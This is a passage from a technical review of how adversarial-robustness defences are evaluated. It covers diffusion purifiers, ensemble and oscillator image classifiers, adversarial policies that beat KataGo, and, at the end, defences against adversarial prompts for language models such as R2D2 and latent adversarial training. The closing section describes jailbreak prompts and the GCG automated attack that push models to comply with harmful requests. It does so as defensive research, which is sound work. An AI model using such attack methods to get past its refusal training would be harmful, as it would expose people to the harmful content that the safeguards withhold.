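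In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing each input only once understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit it, and that averaging gradients over all purifications makes attacks ineffective. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) agreed about repeated testing but found faults in the earlier gradient code, including that of Wang and colleagues. For example, rounding in a standard software library could make the gradient computation run the diffusion model at slightly different diffusion times from those used in the purification.

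With these faults corrected, Kassis and colleagues tested both defences on CIFAR-10 with ten purifications per image.

| Defence | Gradient | No purification misclassified | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Full | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Full | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The 17.19% figure comes from a harsher test than limiting the attacker to ten real attempts. The test repeats the ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first error, so one unlucky draw can count as a successful attack, even though the defender would draw fresh noise when the attacker submitted that image. The majority vote is less sensitive to luck, and its 39.45% is fairly close to what Li and colleagues found with single purifications.

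Once the gradients were correct, the specialised attacks added little. Under majority voting, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy, which differed from the standard attack's result by three images out of 256. DiffHammer was less effective than the standard attack against GDMP. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at intermediate diffusion steps, did no better than the standard attack on DiffPure.

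Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less well. It left DiffPure with 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack limits a perceptual distance instead of the perturbation's norm, so DiffPure's low accuracy reflects both a stronger attack and a different kind of perturbation. The same attack reduced an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 0.78%.

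The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again, which standard software does not do by default. The original attack therefore had almost no useful information about how the input affected the result. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% under majority voting and 2.73% when a single error counted as a successful attack.

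Researchers differ on which part of the system fails. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack steers the diffusion model into producing adversarial images. Chen and colleagues observed that the purified image still belonged to the original class but retained some of the perturbation, and they blame the classifier's sensitivity to it. Lee and Kim's results suggest that the classifier is at least part of the problem. With DiffPure's purifier in front, an adversarially trained classifier kept 58.24% accuracy, compared with 51.13% for an ordinary one of similar size. The two explanations are compatible, since an attacker can steer the purifier towards small changes that the classifier is sensitive to.

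### Classifying with the diffusion model

Chen and colleagues removed the separate classifier. They used a diffusion model that takes a class label as well as a noisy image and predicts the noise. If the image shows a cat, the model should predict the noise more accurately when given the label "cat" than when given "dog". The classifier adds noise to the image at many levels, measures the average squared error E_y for each label y, and sets

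p(y | x) = exp(−E_y) / Σ_k exp(−E_k)

so the label with the smallest error wins.

A classifier built from an optimal diffusion model provably compares the input with real examples of each class, and has been found to have 100% robust accuracy. But "optimal" here means having the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images. Such a model has in effect stored the clean version of each test image, which lies very close to the adversarial one, so the perfect score is weak evidence of robustness on new images.

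Their actual classifier was much less robust to ℓ∞ attacks, so they added a step that adjusts the input before classification. The step makes five small changes that lower the diffusion model's error without using a label, and moves no pixel by more than 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with attack budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks also used generated images.

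| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ training | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| ℓ2 training | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Perceptual training | 75.59% | 47.07% | 64.06% | 39.65% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier with adjusted input | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

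DiffPure's result on the spatial attack is far below the 55.0% that Nie and colleagues reported, though the classifiers differ. Perceptual training now does much better than DiffPure on this attack.

The diffusion classifier's result under the spatial attack needs checking, because its accuracy on 512 images was exactly the same with and without the attack. The classifier may be that robust to spatial changes, or the attack may not have worked properly on it. Raising the spatial budget until accuracy collapses would help distinguish the two.

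The adjustment step accounts for about 40 points of ℓ∞ accuracy, and the main attack used BPDA, which ignores that step when computing the gradient. Chen and colleagues defend this choice by reporting similar accuracy under BPDA (69.92%) and the exact gradient (69.53%), but memory limits restricted the comparison to a single adjustment, not the five that the defence uses. They also found that their classifier's gradients varied far less than DiffPure's, which counts against randomness as the explanation. But *TARO* (2026), which proposes another optimisation-based purifier, says that a correct attack must differentiate through the entire adjustment process, including its second derivatives. Until someone does this for all five adjustments, the 35.94% accuracy measured without adjustment is more reliable than the 75.67% measured with it.

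An independent check would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues left the diffusion classifier out of their comparison because it takes thousands of times as much compute to run as DiffPure.

### Choosing the noise level

DiffPure has to add enough noise to remove the perturbation without destroying the content of the image, so the right amount depends on the perturbation. Nie and colleagues found that the best value of t* on CIFAR-10 was 0.15 for spatial attacks and lower for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. (Their text gives 0.075 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, but their main experiments swap these values.) For the comparison on unseen attacks they used 0.125, which lies between the best values for the individual attacks. They used 0.4 and 0.5 for photographs of faces with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, though these images are also larger, and larger images keep their content under more noise.

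The researchers had to attack the defence to find these values. The diffusion model had never seen an adversarial example, but its settings reflected the size of the perturbations they expected. Lee and Kim write that without adversarial examples "proper validation of hyperparameters is impossible in general", and they chose their own settings by testing against PGD. Their version purifies each image eight times, and they used different amounts of noise for each dataset.

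Tuning against a weak attack can also give the wrong setting. The original experiments on CIFAR-10 used a t* of 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks, or 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps. Li and colleagues attacked with full gradients and found that going from 100 to 150 steps raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. In Lee and Kim's tests, robustness kept improving up to about 200 steps. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet.

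The diffusion classifier has a similar setting, which limits how far the adjustment step may move each pixel. Chen and colleagues tried several limits on 100 test images under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 and chose 8/255, the same as the attacker's budget. They therefore used the ℓ∞ attack to tune the defence, yet they count it as unseen in their comparison.

### Purifiers trained on adversarial examples

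If exposure to adversarial examples causes overfitting, training a purifier on them should make the purifier less effective against other attacks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, using a GAN that fills in missing parts of images. Their system randomly masks patches of the input, and sometimes adds noise, before the GAN restores it. They trained the GAN further on FGSM examples, penalising it when the classifier misclassified the restored image, and kept the classifier fixed.

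The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and with an ℓ2 budget of 1 in the last column.

| Damage to the input | FGSM training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | No | 93.36% | 16.60% | 0.00% | 15.04% |
| Mask | Yes | 93.36% | 91.99% | 36.72% | 22.46% |
| Noise and mask | No | 84.18% | 55.08% | 70.90% | 63.09% |
| Noise and mask | Yes | 90.04% | 89.84% | 84.57% | 68.75% |

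With masking alone, the purifier overfitted to FGSM. It handled FGSM examples almost as well as clean images but failed on most PGD examples. Adding noise nearly closed the gap, and Lin and colleagues conclude that random damage prevents the purifier from learning too much about the training attack.

However, the ℓ∞ results with noise probably overstate robustness. Before the extra training, accuracy was higher under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, but a working PGD attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM's single step. These attacks used BPDA, which had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points. Lin and colleagues also report slightly better results than DiffPure on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and spatial attacks, but they compare against DiffPure's original figures, which later attacks have lowered.

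Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained DiffPure's diffusion model further on examples from three-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise n in an image. Theirs, called ADBM, learns to predict

n + c · δ

where δ is the adversarial perturbation and c depends on the noise level. Removing the predicted noise should therefore remove the perturbation as well. They tested it with full gradients and 20 purifications per attack step, using budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2. The adversarially trained network in the table also trained on about 50 million generated images, and its figures come from AutoAttack.

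| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Even under this stronger attack, DiffPure resists ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations much better than the ℓ∞-trained network does, so the original claim about unseen attacks partly holds. However, its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks is 28.5 points lower. The comparison includes no networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. It also does not let the attacker resubmit an image, which would help against a randomized purifier but not against a deterministic network.

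Training on ℓ∞ examples did not make ADBM worse against the other two norms. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 points for ℓ∞, 5.3 for ℓ1 and 2.5 for ℓ2, though the ℓ2 gain is about the size of the variation between runs. The random noise makes the details of any one attack harder to recognise, which may explain why the purifier, unlike the masked GAN, did not overfit.

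## Oscillatory networks and multi-resolution ensembles

Two other defences trained without adversarial examples change the design of the classifier, whereas purifiers clean the image and leave the classifier unchanged. "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several versions of each image and takes a vote among its layers. Oscillatory Predictive Learning builds the network from units that pull each other towards agreement. The reported robust accuracies of both are close to or above those of the best adversarially trained networks, but only the first has had an independent evaluation.

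### Several resolutions and a vote among layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took their idea from human vision. The eye constantly makes small jumps, so a person classifies a stream of slightly different views. Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged to the same size and stacked into one input. Each copy has random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

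They also trained a simple classifier on the output of each inner layer. When an attack on the final output made the network classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers' classifiers still classified the image as a dog. The layers' combined vote is therefore harder to fool than the final output alone.

Averaging the layers' scores would let the attacker win by driving one layer's score very high. To prevent this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine the scores with a procedure they call CrossMax:

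1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median score (or the third-highest, when the voters are layers of one network). The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose three layers score "dog" and "car" as (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 20), where an attack has manipulated the third layer. The average is 1.7 for "dog" and 7.3 for "car", so "car" wins. Step 1 changes the scores to (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and step 2 changes nothing here. The median is then 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" wins.

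The table gives accuracies without adversarial training, using a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The attack was the "rand" version of AutoAttack at 8/255, run on 128 or 512 images.

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| With a vote among layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
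| Three such networks combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |

The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Adding a little FGSM training raised the combined networks' scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

Some of these figures were doubtful from the start. For a smaller network trained from scratch, the paper lists a robust accuracy of 64.06%, but only 44.53% after the second of the suite's two attacks. The figures probably differ because the final evaluation reclassified the attacked images with fresh random noise, and some that had fooled the network during the attack no longer did. The lower figure is more relevant when an attacker can resubmit an image.

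Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons for trusting the gradients. They hypothesised that a network is usually robust if its adversarial examples are interpretable, and attacks with a large budget produced changes that people could recognise, such as a pear divided into two apples. They also replaced the third step of CrossMax with an average in an adversarially trained version, and accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They considered this drop too small for that step to have been masking the gradients. But both versions kept the random noise, so the comparison could not detect masking caused by it.

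### The independent evaluation

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the noise and CrossMax both cause severe gradient masking. The evaluators trained single networks with the official code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255, improving the attack one step at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
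| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the network that averaged its layers' scores, then using the resulting images against the real defence. Those images should have failed if CrossMax had made the network robust. Attacking the defence directly probably worked less well because CrossMax takes each class's score from only a few layers, and those layers can change at every step, so the attacker learns little about the others from the gradient.

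The noise made the loss surface extremely spiky. When the evaluators fixed the random draws, the surface became much smoother but still had a large dip where an attack could get stuck.

They also tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one trained so that every input had an adversarial example nearby. An effective attack should always find that example, but the original attack found it for only 60% of inputs.

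The attack gap for the retrained networks is therefore at least 50.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 34.3 on CIFAR-100. The interpretable perturbations were poor evidence of robustness, since the defence produced them and still failed.

The first version of the evaluation reported accuracies near zero because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

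With a correctly bounded attack, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 layers. This is still less than half of the original 48.16%. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. A lecture audience mostly agreed with the model that an attacked house was a road and an attacked sea was a mountain. However, the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often this happens.

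In the original paper, robust accuracy peaked early in fine-tuning and then fell, which looks like robust overfitting without adversarial training. But the attacks used to measure it were too weak, so the rise and fall may partly reflect changes in how hard adversarial examples were for those attacks to find.

### Networks of coupled oscillators

The second defence uses AKOrN, a network design introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024). Each unit in AKOrN, called an oscillator, holds an arrow of length one in N dimensions instead of the single number held by an ordinary neural network unit. When N = 2, the arrow is like the hand of a clock.

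The arrows influence each other through repeated updates:

x_i ← unit( x_i + γ · [ Ω_i x_i + P( c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j ) ] )

Here x_i is the arrow, Ω_i makes it rotate on its own, c_i is a pull from the image, and J_ij sets how strongly arrow j pulls on arrow i. P keeps only the part of the pull at right angles to x_i, γ is the step size, and "unit" restores the length to one. For example, if γ = 1, the arrow has no rotation of its own, and a pull of length one points 60° away from it, the update turns the arrow by about 41°.

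After several updates, the network adds up weighted groups of arrows and measures the length of each sum. A sum is longer when its arrows point in similar directions, because arrows pointing in different directions partly cancel. The network passes these lengths to the next block of oscillators or uses them for the final classification.

The hope is that if a perturbation turns a few arrows the wrong way, their neighbours will pull them back. This is less reassuring against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can alter every pixel and so push the neighbours too.

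AKOrN networks with N = 2, trained only on clean images, kept 51.56% and 58.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with averaged gradients. Low clean accuracy alone does not explain this robustness. An ordinary network trained on noisy images had nearly the same clean accuracy as one version of AKOrN (83.9% against 84.6%). Under attack, the ordinary network kept only 25.5% accuracy, while that version of AKOrN kept 64.9%.

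### Predictive pretraining

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) adds a pretraining stage without labels and calls the combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). The pretraining method, X-PhiNet, comes from *PhiNets* (Ishikawa, Yamada and colleagues, 2024). It makes two randomly altered versions of an image and trains the network to predict its internal representation of one from its representation of the other. A second predictor is then trained to match the representation of the original image produced by a slowly updated copy of the network, whose weights are a moving average of the main network's weights.

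X-PhiNet is inspired by a theory that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, predicts incoming signals. But *Brain-Inspired Stochastic Joint Embedding Representation Learning* (2025) points out that X-PhiNet uses no real sequences in time. It simulates time differences partly by altering the image, so the network learns representations that stay predictable under random alterations. Habibi and colleagues then keep the slow copy, add a classification layer, and train it on labelled clean images.

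They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack-rand because the arrows start in random directions.

| Network | Predictive pretraining | Clean | AutoAttack-rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | No | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN (OPL) | Yes | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The last figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. OPL scored 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Habibi and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 result with 71.29% for DiffPure, which later attacks reduced to about 45%. They also estimate that OPL needed 358 times less training computation than one of the leading adversarially trained networks. That reduction would be a major advance if the robustness is real.

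Increasing the oscillator dimension from 2 to 4 raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%. Miyato and colleagues had found the same pattern without the pretraining, with 93.51% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that individual features cannot follow the attacker's gradient, while four-dimensional oscillators have enough freedom to do so.

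Alternatively, both networks may have adversarial examples that the attack finds only when N = 4. This is plausible because the update can overshoot. If the pull is ten times as long as the arrow and comes from 10° away, the update turns the arrow by about 60°, whereas without P it would turn by about 9°. Repeated overshooting could make the output react erratically to tiny changes in the image, which would spoil the gradients. Miyato and colleagues describe the arrows at N = 2 as noisy from one step to the next, and removing P cut robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1%, a surprising effect given that P only changes how far each arrow turns. Measuring the pulls in a trained network would show whether they are strong enough to cause this.

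### The paper's tests for masking

Habibi and colleagues ran PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and measured accuracies of 79.80%, 77.90%, 76.51% and 76.10%. They take the steady decline as a sign that the gradients are informative. The small drop between 50 and 100 steps suggests that 100 steps are nearly enough for this attack, but a better attack could still exist, because accuracy also levels off when PGD follows misleading gradients. Against the multi-resolution ensemble, for example, 500 steps of plain PGD left accuracy at 54.0%, although adversarial examples existed for most of the images that were still classified correctly.

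Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%. It did no better than the gradient attacks, which rules out the most obvious failures, since a better result would have been strong evidence of gradient masking. Partial masking remains possible because random search is usually much weaker than a working gradient attack. Square Attack also keeps or discards changes based on the network's scores, and random starting directions make comparisons between those scores less reliable.

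Most worryingly, PGD examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below its accuracy under AutoAttack-rand. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, transferred examples again lowered accuracy more than a direct attack did, to 78.52% compared with 82.11% for PGD with 100 steps. As with Target Training, the direct attacks must have missed adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the accuracy further.

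Pretraining also helped less against the transferred examples. It added 11.65 points to AKOrN's accuracy under AutoAttack-rand but only 3.54 points under the transferred ℓ∞ attack, from 67.05% to 70.59%, and clean accuracy also rose by 1.82 points. Without pretraining, the direct attack on AKOrN was still stronger than the transferred one. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from pretraining making the network harder to attack directly.

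A deterministic variant, in which the arrows always start in the same directions, scored 76.81%, so the high score does not require random starts. The attacker can compute this variant's gradient without averaging, but even an exact gradient can mislead the attack if the updates distort the loss surface. The variant could also have been tested with the standard version of AutoAttack, which runs all four attacks, but its reported score comes from the protocol used for the randomised network.

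A more informative transfer test would use the N = 4 network as the source, because it has the same design and training as the N = 2 network and gradient attacks on it almost always succeed. If its adversarial examples also fooled the N = 2 network, the difference in robustness between the two networks would be largely due to masking. If they failed, the conjecture about tight coupling would be more plausible.

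No independent evaluation of OPL appears to have been published. Habibi and colleagues measured about the same robust accuracy for AKOrN as Miyato and colleagues, but they used the same family of attacks, so their result confirms the earlier measurement without establishing that AKOrN is robust.

### Choosing a design by its attack score

OPL's training uses no adversarial examples, but its designers compared the robust accuracy of about two dozen configurations, with different oscillator dimensions, numbers of updates, pretraining methods and loss weights. For example, 400 epochs of pretraining with X-PhiNet gave 76.56% robust accuracy, while the same number with BYOL gave 46.15%.

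Picking one configuration out of two dozen conveys about as much information as five yes-or-no answers, far too little to memorise adversarial examples. Adversarial training, by comparison, adjusts millions of weights on millions of examples. But choosing N = 2 over N = 4 alone changed the measured accuracy by more than 76 points. A network can score highly on AutoAttack-rand either because it has few adversarial examples or because the attack cannot find them, so choosing by that score can select for masking. The designer would then be fitting the network to the attack suite through configuration choices instead of training.

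Chance is a smaller concern, because two research groups each found a difference of more than 50 points between N = 2 and N = 4, which is too large to be luck. The CIFAR-100 result is also some evidence that the setting wasn't just a lucky choice for one dataset, though it used the same attack. Still, the robust setting seems fragile. Two runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, and the less robust one had the higher clean accuracy. Either some unlisted setting differed or the outcome can depend heavily on the random seed.

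Keeping the final attack out of tuning would help only if it differed enough from the attacks used during development. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran AutoAttack-rand only at the end, without tuning against it, but they had developed their defence using two closely related gradient attacks. The noise and CrossMax gave all three attacks misleading gradients.

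## Go programs and language models facing new attackers

For most of the image defences, it was unclear whether the attack had failed because of misleading gradients. This is much less of a problem in Go, because researchers can train a new opponent against each defended program, and the opponent learns by playing, without using the program's gradients.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions already play above human level with 64 visits.

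*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. (A player captures connected stones by occupying every empty point next to them.) KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, whereas a human player would capture the small group inside first.

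KataGo ordinarily trains against copies of itself, which also try to win. In this section, exposure therefore means only training on games against an opponent that has learned to exploit the program, or on positions from such games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The adversaries had no access to the defended network's weights, but they could query it on any position and used this to predict its replies. The rules of Go determine which moves any opponent can make, so a program that beats the old adversary but loses to a new one has an attack gap.

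In the table, the adversary always used 600 visits. The last column compares the computation that went into the adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, with the computation that went into the program it attacked.

| Program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
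| Attack positions, December 2023 | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New, cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New, not cyclic | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | New, cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
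| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separate, cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer, no attack positions | Original | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer, no attack positions | New, cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

At 512 visits the defended program searches slightly less than its opponent, but that doesn't explain the losses. When Tseng and colleagues cut the search of three such adversaries to 64 visits, the adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games.

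### Hand-built attack positions

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more such positions. After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a later version of that adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which started from a much earlier version, learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a place where a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer found that older versions also misjudged these positions, so training on rings probably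 did not create the weakness.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training games. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, starting from the same point as before and using only 293 more GPU-days. KataGo's own training had taken 41,511 GPU-days by then, so someone who already had a working adversary could update it with less than 1% of that compute.

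The updated adversary builds larger, more oblong rings. Against the December version at 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that version. The weakness it exploits therefore already existed in December, and the added positions had not removed it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence simulates an arms race, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, Tseng and colleagues first trained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo.

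KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary when it had 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because the old games stayed in its training data. Finding attacks took far more compute than learning to resist them, with 5,114 GPU-days spent on the attacks and 282 on the defence over the nine rounds.

The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the first eight adversaries, but the ninth won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

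The undefended KataGo has the same architecture as the final program, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of exposure. At 4,096 visits, the undefended version lost 97% of games to an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, while the exposed version lost 59% to one trained for 7,337. So exposure made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it could search for longer. The benefit is less clear with little search, since one of the separate adversaries was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended version. Exposure also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The undefended version won 66% of games between the two, though both are far stronger than any human.

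Failure to train a good adversary is weak evidence of robustness. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions they were trained to beat, yet the ninth adversary later beat all those versions. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the two separate adversaries had reached a real limit when they stopped improving.

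All nine adversaries used rings, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. Some set up the inner group early and let KataGo surround it, while others first claimed territory and let KataGo invade. A human can defend against all nine in the same way. KataGo had trained on thousands of GPU-days' worth of attacks without learning the general rule, which is a clear case of overfitting to those attacks.

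### A transformer that never saw the attack

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether stones are safe, and that this test might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games, with no attack positions. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits and better than them with 65,536.

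The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78%, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Someone who saw only the first result could have wrongly concluded that changing the architecture had solved the problem without any exposure to attacks.

The attack took a lot of compute relative to the transformer's 563 GPU-days of training, mainly because the transformer had so little training. The 467% in the table also includes the 2,223 GPU-days used for the original adversary.

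Several checks suggest that the ring weakness does not come from the architecture. A small convolutional network trained in a similar way was also highly vulnerable to the new adversary, so the attack does not work only on transformers, despite the adversary's extra training against one. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and remained so as it grew stronger. It also lost on 13×13 boards and misjudged a ring on an 11×11 board, which makes it less likely that the cause was having too few layers to analyse a whole board. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that neither copy tries to reach.

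The transformer and the December 2023 version of KataGo almost never lost to the original adversary, but both lost most games to a retrained one, although only KataGo had trained on attack positions. The comparison is rough because the transformer was a weaker player with far less training, and the tests used different amounts of search. Still, it provides no evidence that avoiding attacks during training improves generalisation.

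Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report more encouraging results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it on a million games between strong human players, with a purely convolutional network as a control. Both then played the original adversary from 24 recorded positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the games and the mixed one 23.91%. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning each point.

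Starting with the ring in place makes this a demanding test of whether a network can handle rings, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The pure transformer had done even better against the original adversary, in games from an ordinary opening, and still lost most games once the adversary adapted.

### Three defences against adversarial prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial prompt is such a request reworded, or with text added, to make the model comply. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and there is no standard limit on how much an attacker may change the request. The only firm constraint is that the model's answer must provide the harmful content. Researchers usually have another model judge whether it does.

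The most direct defence is to train on adversarial prompts. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, does this with R2D2, a seven-billion-parameter model that learns to refuse prompts generated by GCG, an automated attack. R2D2 remained useful for ordinary tasks, scoring above one larger model on a test of conversation.

In one set of HarmBench's results, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, nor did eight other methods, including two variants of GCG. Six more methods succeeded on 5% to 10% of requests, but plain harmful requests with no attack also succeeded 10% of the time, so these results aren't evidence of a gap between attacks. Many of the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests a set of only about twenty requests, so we can't use these figures to judge how well R2D2 generalises.

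R2D2 trains on finished prompts, whereas latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from a prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a part f, which turns the prompt x into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an answer. The training loss on a harmful request is

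L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is a harmless answer and δ is a perturbation of the activations. For each request, the trainer also has a harmful answer, and uses PGD to look for a δ that makes the model more likely to give it. Training then makes the model give the harmless answer despite δ.

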